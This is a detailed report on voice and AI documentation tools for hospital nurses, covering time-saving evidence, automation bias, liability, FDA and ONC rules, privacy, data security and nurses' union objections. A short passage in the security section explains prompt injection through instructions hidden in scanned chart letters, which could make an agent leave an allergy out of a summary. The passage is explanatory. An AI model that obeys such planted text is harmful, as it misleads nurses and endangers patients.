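Most of the saving came from entering information, which took 13 minutes less. Nurses also spent about two minutes less taking notes. Logging in, walking to a computer and waiting for one took about one minute less, so fewer trips to the computer explain little of the saving. Looking up information and reviewing entries took about two minutes more.

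Schwabe's team did not record how many residents each nurse cared for on the observed days. If the second shift was quieter, the difference would look like time saved by the app. Voize also employed the first author and the observers, although researchers from the Charité hospital in Berlin trained the observers. Eight nurses dropped out, and only 18 of the remaining 44 named the app as their main way of documenting.

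It is also unclear whether the records remained as good, because nobody checked them for errors. Nurses rated their documentation as somewhat less complete after the app arrived, but the change was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Care home nurses record less than hospital nurses. If the same 28% applied to the 75 to 90 minutes that nurses on two Duke units spent in flowsheets, they would save 21 to 25 minutes per 12-hour shift. This is a rough estimate, because hospital flowsheets have many more rows and speech may be less efficient for some of them.

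HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing* describes a case study that found a similar saving in hospitals at Bon Secours Mercy Health, an American health system based in Cincinnati. The study, by Brian Weirich, LeAnn Martin and Allison Corbin, found that nurses using ambient documentation saved 20.6 minutes per 12-hour shift while caring for an average of 4.5 patients. It covered four tasks: daily safety and care checks, fluid balance, vital signs and the head-to-toe assessment.

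Weirich and colleagues also give a larger figure, 36.3 minutes or about 5% of the shift, which is an extrapolation of what the whole health system could save if other units matched the leading ones. The 20.6 minutes they actually report is just under 3% of the shift.

Weirich had a stake in the project. Before the study, he led the health system's plan to help develop a nursing tool with an outside partner, according to Guelich (2024) in *Nursing-Focused AI Ambient Scribes with Mark Townsend of Bon Secours Mercy Health*. He is now chief nursing officer at Microsoft, which sells such a tool. Martin and Corbin were his colleagues at Bon Secours Mercy Health. Neither HealthExec nor Guelich names the product, so it is unclear whether it was Microsoft's.

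Mercy, a health system based in Missouri, uses Microsoft's Dragon Copilot. Mercy (2025) published figures supplied by Microsoft, including a saving of 8 to 24 minutes per shift for "high-use nurses". The average for all of Mercy's nurses is presumably lower.

The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) includes a much larger figure from the same health system. One Mercy nurse reported saving about two hours of charting in a 12-hour shift, five times the top of Microsoft's range for heavy users. Her estimate may be right for her own shifts, but a hospital should not base its staffing plans on one nurse's report. The article also advertises a webinar that the association was hosting with Microsoft.

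These studies mainly concern entering information, so they provide little evidence about how much time search or summaries might save. Chen and colleagues offer a partial guide. They analysed 110,457 logs from three Taiwanese hospitals in the month before the hospitals adopted AI handoff drafts, and found that nurses took an average of 3.5 to 4.3 minutes per patient to write a handoff document. For a nurse with five patients, that is 17 to 22 minutes per shift.

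A draft could save at most the time nurses spend writing, and in practice it would save less because they would need to check and correct it. Oracle's summary is also meant to reduce the time nurses spend reading charts, but that saving would depend on how much of the chart they still read.

### How the measurements can mislead

Nurses' estimates, observation and EHR logs can give different figures for time saved, just as they do for time spent on documentation. In the German study, nurses estimated that the app saved them 31 minutes per shift, while observers recorded 15. They had also overestimated how long documentation took before the app, at 67 minutes instead of 54. Schwabe's team suggests that people remember tedious and frequently interrupted work as taking longer than it did. Surveys can therefore show that nurses feel relieved, but they are a poor measure of time saved.

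Observers avoid this problem, but they are expensive and may change how nurses work. A nurse might use a new app more diligently while someone is timing her.

Logs cover every nurse on every shift at little cost. Their main weakness with voice tools is that they may not count time spent talking. Suppose a nurse normally types five values in 40 seconds. With a voice tool, she dictates them for 20 seconds, reads the draft for 15 and taps once to approve it. She saves 5 seconds, but a log that records only activity on the screen might show almost no documentation time.

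Logs differ in how they handle pauses, so a long dictation might count in full at one hospital and not at all at another. A hospital that compares typing with speech should check how its logs count both, ideally by timing a few nurses with a stopwatch.

A voice tool replaces some typing with checking, and researchers can easily miss the extra work. The German observers recorded nurses spending an average of 1.5 minutes per shift reviewing entries after the app arrived, up from 0.8. That seems short for a tool whose entries all need approval. Nurses probably checked many entries while dictating, and the observers may have counted this as ordinary documentation. *Beyond Time Saved*, a published comment on the study, argues that researchers should measure writing, reviewing, looking up and verifying separately.

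Time savings can also come from careless review. A nurse who approves ten entries without reading them will appear more efficient than one who finds and corrects a wrong pulse.

The nurses in the German study volunteered, and most of the health systems in Rotenstein's study let clinicians opt in. People who choose to try a new tool are often more comfortable with technology or more frustrated with typing than their colleagues, so their time savings may not be typical. Bon Secours Mercy Health avoided this problem by expecting all nurses to use its tool during every patient interaction, and HealthExec reports that adoption improved when managers made this clear. A hospital that leaves the choice to its nurses may save less time.

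In any large group, some people or units will do much better than average. In Rotenstein's study, the 37 doctors in training who used scribes saved 94 minutes of documentation, about six times the average for all users. A vendor could badly mislead a hospital about what to expect by quoting that number, even though it is accurate.

The 36.3-minute figure from Bon Secours Mercy Health has a similar problem. Weirich and colleagues attribute the gap between units to leadership and adoption. That may be partly right, but a leading unit might also have had quieter rooms, more stable patients or a good month. Its result would then be difficult to repeat elsewhere, even with good managers.

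Percentages can also make a small change look large. The largest time reduction in the same study was 94%, for daily safety and care checks. If those checks had taken two minutes, the saving would be less than two minutes.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial now under way could separate the effect of the software from other changes on the ward. According to its registration (NCT07456241), the University of Wisconsin started *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time* on 5 May 2026 at UW Health's East Madison Hospital and plans to enrol 250 registered nurses and nursing assistants. Their software listens to conversations with patients and drafts discrete data for the flowsheets. The trial will measure staff wellbeing and time spent in flowsheets. The university has not reported results.

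The trial has a stepped-wedge design. The researchers randomly assign each hospital unit to one of three starting dates, and every unit eventually gets the tool.

| Week | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Usual charting | Usual charting | Usual charting |
| 8 to 10 | AI available | Usual charting | Usual charting |
| 11 to 13 | AI available | AI available | Usual charting |
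| From 14 | AI available | AI available | AI available |

Suppose nurses in all three groups spend 85 minutes per shift in flowsheets in week 7. In week 9 the hospital deletes some unnecessary rows. By week 10, the time has fallen to 65 minutes in the first group and 77 minutes in the other two. A before-and-after comparison of the first group would attribute the whole 20-minute drop to the AI. But the time also fell by 8 minutes in the other groups, so about 8 of the 20 minutes came from deleting rows and the other 12 from the AI.

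Random assignment also prevents the most enthusiastic units from going first. If they did, their enthusiasm could look like an effect of the software.

The trial's steps are only three weeks apart, so many nurses will still be learning the software when the next group starts. After week 14 every group has it, which makes long-term effects harder to measure. The trial also takes place at a single hospital and randomises whole units, so one unusual unit could influence the result more than you would expect with 250 planned participants.

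Participants must also be willing to use ambient technology, so the trial does not eliminate volunteer bias. If nurses review drafts in a separate app, a measure of flowsheet time might miss that work. Even a clear result would apply only indirectly to Oracle's spoken charting, because nurses in the trial do not have to dictate each value.

Oracle's customers could use the same design. Hospitals often introduce new software a few units at a time anyway, so BayCare or Kern could randomize the order and record the same measures on every unit from the start. This would cost little more than an ordinary rollout and would give the first credible figure for how much time the nurse version saves.

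## Checking, responsibility and the law

Oracle relies on clinicians to catch its software's mistakes. Doctors have to review, edit and submit whatever the agent drafts, according to Mboizi, and Oracle describes its agents as help for people who are still "applying their professional judgment". The only approval step Oracle seems to have described for nurses is for spoken charting, in its 2025 accessibility report. Nurses can act on a search result or a summary without confirming anything.

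### What a nurse has time to check

A nurse can check a potassium result in seconds, but when she charts by voice she has to compare every drafted value with what she measured. If she charted all of her 631 to 875 manual entries this way and spent three seconds checking each, the checking would take 32 to 44 minutes per shift. Nurses on two Duke units spent a total of 75 to 90 minutes in flowsheets, so careful checking could use up much of the time that charting by voice saves.

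A nurse who types can check each number as she enters it, but one who dictates doesn't see the numbers until afterwards, when another patient may already be calling.

Summaries are the hardest to check. Suppose a nurse has five patients, each summary contains 20 statements, and she needs 15 seconds to find the source of each one. Checking all 100 statements would take 25 minutes, longer than the 17 to 22 minutes nurses in Taiwan would have needed to write five handoff documents themselves. In practice she will check a few statements or none.

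One nurse in *Value Co‐Creation Between Nurses and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, said that repeatedly guiding and correcting AI output was "actually quite exhausting". That nurse was using several rounds of prompts, which Oracle's software may not require. Fatigue also affects how carefully people check. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* cites reviews that link over-reliance on software to complex tasks, mental load and the effort of verification, all of which a nurse faces when taking over five patients at seven in the evening.

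### Experiments with wrong AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

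| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and could have rated it without help. A nurse can check her own dictation more easily than they could check the rating, because she has just taken the measurement, but an incoming nurse would find a summary harder to check because she didn't see what happened during the day.

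Other experiments had similar results. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, and wrong advice made people less accurate than they were unaided. (The tenfold figure is presumably an odds ratio, since accuracy above 10% can't increase tenfold.) *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a biased model. Doctors also followed a language model's faulty reasoning in a randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.

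Training probably offers some protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a strong protective effect of training level in a breast imaging simulation, but the simulation included only 20 residents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

People may be less easily led in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient and others did not. The researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell the two groups' notes apart. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show how often they noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

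Human review can also change many decisions when it is the reviewer's main task, whereas ward nurses have to fit their checking in between patients. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI, describes a Medicare pilot in which software screens requests for treatment. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the reviewers overturned about 58% of the cases that the software had not approved (22 of every 38).

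None of these studies measured how well nurses catch errors in a drafted flowsheet entry or handoff summary. The closest evidence is the small test with discharge notes, in which five of six doctors removed a treatment the software had invented.

Too little trust can also cause harm, for example if a nurse ignores a correct warning. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. About 27% tended to trust AI too much and 32% tended to resist it. The survey measured intentions, so the nurses may behave differently on a shift.

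### Source links and shorter drafts

A vendor could reply that good design makes checking much faster. If a link beside each statement cut the check from 15 seconds to five, the nurse with 100 statements would need about eight minutes instead of 25. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* offers some indirect support, reporting that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

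According to the same review, explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A source link takes the nurse to the surgeon's note itself, while an explanation is more text from the same software, so links are probably the better safeguard. But a nurse may see a link, assume the statement is sound and never open it, and links can't reveal what the software left out.

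Shorter drafts help most with spoken charting, where the nurse has to check the draft against her memory of what she said. A shorter summary has fewer statements to check but leaves out more of the chart.

A hospital could measure this cheaply by planting errors in practice charts and counting how many its nurses catch, with and without links. It should run the test near the end of a shift as well as in a quiet training room.

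### Who answers for a wrong entry

In this invented example, a nurse measures a patient's hourly urine output the day after surgery and says "urine fifteen", but the software drafts 50 mL. She approves it with eleven other values in one tap. An output of 15 mL in an hour is a warning sign in an adult, but 50 mL is normal, so no range check stops the entry. A doctor checks the flowsheet at three o'clock and sees nothing wrong, and the evening summary describes the patient's urine output as steady. The night nurse notices that the urine bag is almost empty only after his kidneys have been failing for hours.

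The nurse's name is on the entry. The American Nurses Association, in its 2022 position statement on AI, holds that nurses remain accountable for their practice even when technology fails. State nursing boards license nurses and can discipline them even if nobody sues. The boards also set standards for records. The Texas board, for example, requires nurses to document a patient's status and care accurately and completely.

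In a lawsuit, the patient would have to show that a reasonably careful nurse would have caught the error and that the error caused his injury. The nurse's lawyer might point out that the screen showed twelve values in small type, or that she had six patients that day.

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the patient would probably sue the hospital whether or not he also sued the nurse. The hospital may also have made its own mistakes, such as switching the software on without testing it, ignoring nurses' reports of misheard numbers, or leaving them no time to check.

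The patient could sue the software maker, arguing that the product was defective or that the company was careless in designing it. This is the least certain of the claims, because states differ on whether software counts as a product under liability law, and courts have decided few cases about AI in health care. The company would also point to the nurse's approval in its defense. A contract with the hospital may limit what the company has to pay, or require the hospital to cover the company's costs.

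The approval tap can therefore protect the software maker in court even if it rarely catches an error. In *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, nurses worried that they might still be held responsible for an error caused by AI. American law spreads responsibility more widely, but a nurse could still lose their licence.

The outcome may depend on whether the hospital or the vendor kept the audio, which they could use to establish if the nurse said "fifteen" or "fifty". If they deleted it after transcription, the log shows only that she approved 50.

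Nurses give no such approval for search results or summaries. But if the night nurse gave Mr. Keller a drink because his summary still listed clear liquids, his lawyer would ask why she hadn't checked his chart, which contained the order to stop food and drink.

### When the software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress narrowed that category in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA staff (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), explains the current position. The law does not count electronic patient records, or software that transfers, stores, converts or displays data, as medical devices. These exclusions do not cover software that interprets the data to diagnose or treat a patient.

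Software that supports clinical decisions can still escape regulation as a device, but only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

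In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria with a revised version, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options fails the third criterion, but the FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

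A chart search that displays the last three potassium results is almost certainly not a medical device. Spoken charting probably isn't either, since it converts speech into data and stores it. Faruq and Deoras say that routine vital signs taken at separate times do not generally count as a pattern, but they class software as a device if it analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from the EHR to warn of a patient's decline. If Oracle added such a warning to its charting tool, the warning function would probably need FDA oversight.

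Summaries are closer to counting as medical devices. One that restates the chart is probably not a device. But if Mr. Keller's summary connected his dizziness with his falling haemoglobin and added "likely internal bleeding, call the surgeon now", it would be giving a specific diagnosis in an urgent situation. The FDA treats several similar functions as devices, reasoning that automation bias gets worse when a clinician has no time to consider other information. Vendors therefore have a reason to leave out that warning, even though it is what would help the night nurse most.

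Oracle says on its product page that some features may depend on regulatory approval or clearance, but does not say which. If the nurse version falls outside the device rules, the FDA will not have reviewed its error rates, and hospitals will have to test it themselves.

### What developers must disclose about AI

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets a second group of federal rules, which cover EHR certification. Hospitals rely on this certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, its known risks, and how well it performs.

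This requirement ends on 28 December 2026, when a new rule known as HTI-5 takes effect. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives that date. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Fred Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to keep reviewing how they manage the risks of these tools. The rule keeps the basic privacy and security requirements.

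The outgoing rule may never have covered all of the nurse version. It applies to software that learns from data and supports decisions by producing a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis", according to the definition quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A summary arguably fits, because the software selects what matters and the nurse plans a shift around the summary. Spoken charting classifies words into rows, but mainly to record care rather than to support decisions. A search that only retrieves stored values probably isn't covered.

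Oracle's product page doesn't name its language models, but this doesn't show that Oracle broke the rule. Developers could provide the information inside the software, through "direct display, drill down, or link out", according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

ONC dropped the requirement partly because clinicians rarely opened the information during care and partly because compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the change, and some replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety. These commenters have the better argument, because a committee deciding whether to buy a summary tool needs a description of its training data, even if a nurse at the bedside has little use for one, and the FDA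 does not review software that falls outside its device rules.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring it again with every model update and keeping a record of the outputs that staff reverse. For the nurse version, that record could include each drafted value that a nurse changes before filing it. The FDA's guidance also recommends describing a tool's data and validation in plain language, but it gives vendors a reason to disclose this only if their software makes recommendations and they want to avoid device regulation.

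### Recordings, privacy and consent

HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, does not require a hospital to get separate permission to record a patient for treatment. If a recording can identify the patient, HIPAA protects it like any other health information. A vendor that handles such recordings for a hospital must sign an agreement limiting how it uses them.

HIPAA also gives patients a right to copies of the records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them. A final rule from November 2026 sets a 15-day deadline for providing these copies, according to Fred Pennic (2026) in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The records clearly include values that a nurse charts by voice. They probably also include a saved summary if nurses used it to plan care. If the software deletes audio after transcription, there is no recording to copy.

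State law mostly governs consent to record. Federal law and most states require the consent of only one person in a conversation, and the nurse can be that person. California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree to the recording or at least know about it, though the details and exceptions vary. Two of the hospital organisations linked to the nurse version are in these states, Kern Medical in California and BayCare in Florida.

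The three functions raise this issue to different degrees:

- **Search:** A nurse who says "show me the last three potassium results" is talking to a device, not holding a conversation. But the microphone could pick up the patient's reply or a visitor's remark.
- **Summaries:** The software drafts them from the chart, so it has no need to record anyone.
- **Spoken charting:** This resembles search, but a nurse may dictate for longer and while the patient is talking. A microphone that works only while she holds down a button would capture less of what others say.

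Ambient capture carries a much greater legal risk. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it had used an AI tool to record a medical visit without consent. The lawsuit also alleges that the drafted note, which a hospital would use to defend itself, falsely stated that the patient had agreed.

### Keeping the data secure

In early 2025 an intruder got into old Cerner servers and took patient data that Oracle had not yet moved to its own cloud. Oracle told affected hospitals that it had discovered the intrusion around 20 February and that the intruder had used stolen customer credentials. It left the hospitals to decide whether the law required them to notify patients.

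The breach happened more than a year before the nurse version went on sale, and nothing suggests it involved the Clinical AI Agent. The breach matters to hospitals that still run the former Cerner system, because they may have patient data in several places, including servers they no longer use every day. Voice software can add audio, transcripts and drafts to the patient data they hold.

An AI agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the language model will read, such as a letter from another clinic scanned into the chart. A model that treated these as the nurse's request might retrieve the wrong information or leave an allergy out of a summary. Mboizi reports that Oracle has defences against prompt injection and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model uses, but gives no test results.

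Those defences would not have stopped the 2025 intruder, who logged in with real credentials. Chart search could make a stolen login more useful if it let the thief ask for every patient with a certain diagnosis instead of opening charts one by one. A hospital can reduce this risk by limiting the agent to the charts each nurse already has permission to open and flagging unusual searches.

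## Nurses' views and the use of saved time

Oracle and the hospitals that buy its software argue that less typing leaves more time for patients. In the title of its March 2026 announcement for hospital doctors, Oracle promised that they would "Spend More Time on Patient Care". Lisa Gulker, the chief nursing officer at Oracle Health, makes a similar case in a podcast episode from The Beat, *Making Healthcare Technology More Human with Lisa Gulker*. AtlantiCare wants its nurses to spend less time at the keyboard and focus more on patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

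The argument has four steps:

1. The tool reduces the time a nurse spends charting.
2. She therefore has free minutes during her shift.
3. She spends those minutes with her patients.
4. The patients get better care, or the nurse is less likely to burn out.

Some evidence suggests that nurses spend less time charting, saving roughly 15 to 20 minutes per shift in studies without control groups. Penn Medicine, which recently gave ambient AI to about 550 inpatient nurses, reports that they spend less time in the EHR and that entries reach the chart sooner, according to HealthTech (2026).

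This may not give nurses usable free time. A saving of 20.6 minutes across 4.5 patients and twelve hours is under five minutes per patient, and much of it probably comes a few seconds at a time. A nurse can't combine those seconds into a long talk with a frightened patient.

Nurses may also save time after the shift. *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, an opinion piece in Fierce Healthcare, describes a nurse in North Carolina who spoke her assessments aloud and approved the resulting documentation as she worked. She went home on time while her colleagues were still typing, so the time saved benefited her rather than her patients.

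Hardly anyone has measured whether nurses spend the saved minutes with patients. The AHA reports "significant improvements in time at the bedside" for nurses at Mercy but gives no number. In AONL's *Advocate Health offers tips to make nurses want to use ambient AI*, two nurse leaders urge hospitals to measure this. At Tampa General Hospital, many nurses using ambient AI described their visits into a phone outside the room, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Stanford, Tampa General are using ambient AI for nurses*. These nurses may have finished charting sooner without necessarily spending more time with patients.

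The evidence on burnout mostly concerns workload in general. American Nurse cites a 2022 advisory from the US Surgeon General, which reported that heavier workloads are associated with nurse burnout. Less charting could plausibly help, but saving 15 or 20 minutes may be too little to matter on a badly staffed ward. The Wisconsin trial should test this more directly, since it measures staff wellbeing.

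### The objections of National Nurses United

National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, has more than 225,000 members. In 2024 its president, Deborah Burger, called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, reports that the union accepts that AI could help its members but objects to how hospitals have used it so far. The union would rather hospitals employed more nurses, and it wants a federal law on minimum staffing.

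One of its fears is that hospitals will use saved minutes to give each nurse more patients. Suppose 20 nurses, each with five patients, save 36.3 minutes per shift, the larger of the two figures from Bon Secours Mercy Health. Together they save about 12 hours, or one nurse's shift. A manager could then schedule 19 nurses and give five of them a sixth patient. On paper the workload is unchanged, but a sixth patient needs unbroken stretches of care, while the saved minutes are scattered through the day. Weirich and colleagues call a saving of this size "economically actionable", according to HealthExec. That phrase could refer to fewer nurses or less overtime.

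Oracle already sells software that influences staffing. Its Clairvia system uses nurses' charting to estimate how ill patients are and how much nursing they need. Hwang (2024) interviewed Allysha Shin, an intensive care nurse at Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles, for *Risky Business*, an article in the union's magazine. Shin says that in about the first six months after Keck adopted Clairvia, the hospital reduced the hours of resource nurses, who help colleagues on the unit, because the software calculated that demand did not justify them. After the nurses demanded to bargain and prepared to picket, management stated in writing that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about the hours of care needed.

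This account comes from one nurse and includes no staffing figures, and Clairvia is a separate product from the Clinical AI Agent. But the account shows how a hospital can use charting to make staffing decisions.

Spoken charting might make acuity scores fairer. Hwang reports that acuity software analyses the chart every four to five hours, and nurses complain that it scores their patients too low partly because nurses have had no time to chart. If entries arrived sooner, as at Penn, the software would count more of the work. It would still miss care that has no row in the flowsheet, such as comforting a patient's family.

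The union also fears surveillance. Its clearest example comes from call centers, where Kaiser Permanente nurses say monitoring tools and AI put speed and cost ahead of quality and safety, according to The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026). KVIA's republished version, *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), adds that seven current and former nurses told the reporter that managers routinely criticised nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call.

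EHR logs already record ward nurses' clicks, and a voice tool could also record when they dictate and what they say. Hospitals have a legitimate reason to look at this data, since they need to know whether anyone uses the software, but the same data could show a manager which nurse uses it least. At Bon Secours Mercy Health, where nurses had to use the tool with every patient, Weirich and colleagues want leaders to "hold teams accountable".

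A third objection is that software may weaken nurses' judgment. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* argues that relying on AI breaks nurses' knowledge into separate tasks, and that automated notes can miss important details. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse with 29 years' experience, told Hwang about an automated handoff report that omitted a medication because a colleague had charted it in an unusual place. Breslin knew the normal treatment for the patient's condition, so he searched the notes and found the entry, which prevented a possibly harmful dose. A new nurse who had learned to rely on such reports might not have searched the notes.

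Breslin's hospital used the reports instead of a spoken handoff between nurses. A hospital that buys Oracle's summaries can keep the spoken handoff, and most of Breslin's objection would then no longer apply.

### The union's survey

National Nurses United surveyed its members from 18 January to 4 March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Most of the questions applied only to nurses whose hospitals used a particular kind of software.

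| Finding | Nurses concerned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Do not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI | All respondents | 60% |
| Their assessment differs from the computer's acuity score | Those whose employers use such scores, about half of respondents | 69% |
| Automated handoff reports do not match their assessment | Those whose employers use such reports, about 12% of respondents | 48% |
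| Cannot change the software's assessments, such as pain scores | Those at facilities with devices that capture images and sound | 29% |
| Cannot change predictive scores, such as the risk of a complication | Those at facilities that use such scores | 40% |

The handoff result is the closest to Oracle's summaries, but it is based on few nurses. If 12% of 2,300 nurses had automated handoffs, 48% of that group is about 130 nurses, or 6% of all respondents. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* repeats the 48% and 29% figures without this context, so both appear to apply to all respondents.

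The union was campaigning on AI when it ran the survey, and members who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The union does not explain how it selected members for the survey or how many it invited. A report that "doesn't match" could omit something dangerous or reflect a trivial difference of opinion. The survey also ended more than two years before Oracle released the nurse version, so many of the nurses were probably judging older software that copied sections of the chart instead of writing a summary.

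### AI terms in nurses' contracts

Unions have started to negotiate limits on AI. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), describes the South Shore agreement in the table as the first of its kind in the state. The other terms come from National Nurses United's *UC registered nurses ratify contract* (2025), NYSNA's *After 41 Days, Historic Nurse Strike Ends* (2026) and Goldstein's *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (2026).

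| Employer | Agreed | Nurses covered | Term on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwell's South Shore University Hospital, New York | 2025 | Not stated | Nurses review AI before the hospital introduces it |
| University of California | November 2025 | 25,000 | Nurses have a central role in selecting, designing and validating new technology |
| Twelve private hospitals in New York City | Early 2026 | More than 20,000 | "Safeguards", the first in these contracts |
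| Allegheny General Hospital, Pittsburgh | October 2026 | About 1,500 | Protection of staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment |

These are the unions' short descriptions, and the contract clauses may be narrower. Fortune (2026) also relies on the union's description of the New York safeguards, which followed a strike of up to 41 days.

The Allegheny agreement is the only one of the four whose AI term mentions staffing, so it most directly addresses nurses' fear of being assigned a sixth patient. California's term could do more to prevent bad software, because it gives nurses a role before the university buys anything. An older contract, from 2024, at Mission Hospital in North Carolina goes further than both by barring the hospital from using AI without the union's approval, according to National Nurses United.

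### What other nurses think

Surveys outside the unions also show limited trust. The website Nurse.org found that 22% of nurses trusted AI tools to support safe care and 39% were unsure, according to *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026). Only 19% believed nurses had a real say in choosing the tools.

Nurses can distrust today's tools and still expect AI to be useful. A 2026 survey of more than 500 American nurses, described in McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, found that they believed strongly in AI's potential but made limited use of it. Berlin and Murphy (2026), in *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing*, report from the same survey that lack of awareness or training is not the main obstacle to wider use. Wider use would probably require data privacy, evidence of safety in real hospitals, and clear accountability.

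Patient safety was also the most common concern in AMN Healthcare's *Survey of Registered Nurses 2025* (2025), which asked nurses familiar with AI to choose their three main concerns. Of these nurses, 45% chose safety, 40% chose a weaker connection with patients, and only 26% chose job replacement. AMN is a staffing company, and its list of answers did not include having to care for more patients, which is the unions' more immediate fear.

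Some nurses welcome automation. Kane, who opposes this view, has heard nurses say that automation and virtual nursing could relieve overwork and understaffing.

The most detailed account of nurses trying a similar tool comes from Jefferson Health, a hospital system in Philadelphia. On three units of its Abington Hospital, nurses speak their assessments aloud and software turns them into flowsheet entries. Becker's Hospital Review's *Can ambient AI work for nurses?* (2026) reports that about 30% of nurses are hesitant to use it. Staff were concerned about legal consequences, environmental effects, relying on the software too much, and a feeling of "performing" for the AI. Colleen Mallozzi, Jefferson's chief nursing informatics officer, said the nurses were used to working quietly while doing three things at once.

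Newer nurses were more hesitant, probably because they were still learning the job. But Mallozzi noticed that nursing students could now hear the reasoning behind an experienced nurse's decisions. This is a useful counterexample to the argument about weaker judgment, at least while experienced nurses still do the reasoning themselves. Unlike Bon Secours Mercy Health, Jefferson plans to make the tool optional after the pilot.

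The American Nurses Association, a professional body, takes a milder position than National Nurses United. It sees "tremendous potential" in AI but says it must support, not replace, professional nursing judgment. In April 2026 it brought together nursing leaders from practice, research, regulation and industry, who called for nurse-led guardrails in a consensus report (American Nurses Association, 2026). Both organisations want nurses involved before hospitals introduce a tool, but they differ, mainly on how far to trust employers in the meantime.

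### Jefferson's 10 million hours

In September 2025, Jefferson announced a goal of saving more than 23,000 clinicians a total of over 10 million hours by 2028, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Jefferson Health debuts AI strategy to ‘reimagine healthcare’*. That is about 435 hours each, or an hour every working day for two years.

By April 2026 Jefferson had counted about 350,000 hours, or 3.5% of its goal of 10 million, mostly from doctors and other clinicians who already had ambient AI. Clinicians were saving an average of 15 to 20 minutes a day. If all 23,000 saved that much on 220 working days a year, it would take six to eight years to reach the goal. To reach it by the end of 2028, Jefferson would have to save about 300,000 hours every month, almost as much as its total so far.

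Jefferson expects tools for its 14,000 nurses to help close the gap. Saving an hour per shift would be an ambitious target for these tools. On the two Duke units, it would have meant cutting the time nurses spent in flowsheets by at least two-thirds.

Jefferson counts the saved hours from the AI tool's logs and checks them through in-person observation. Like Oracle's total of 400,000 hours, Jefferson's result depends on the comparison used to calculate it, which Becker's does not describe. A count of saved hours also doesn't show how people used the time, though the observers could record this too.

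Jefferson's leaders describe several uses for the saved time. President Baligh Yehia wants clinicians to "get back to why they went into medicine", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *‘High-tech and high-touch’*. Mallozzi also wants nurses to have time for lunch, or to take a breath after a patient dies. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare access is now an IT problem*, another executive, Judd Hollander, calls technology central to creating capacity without adding physical space.

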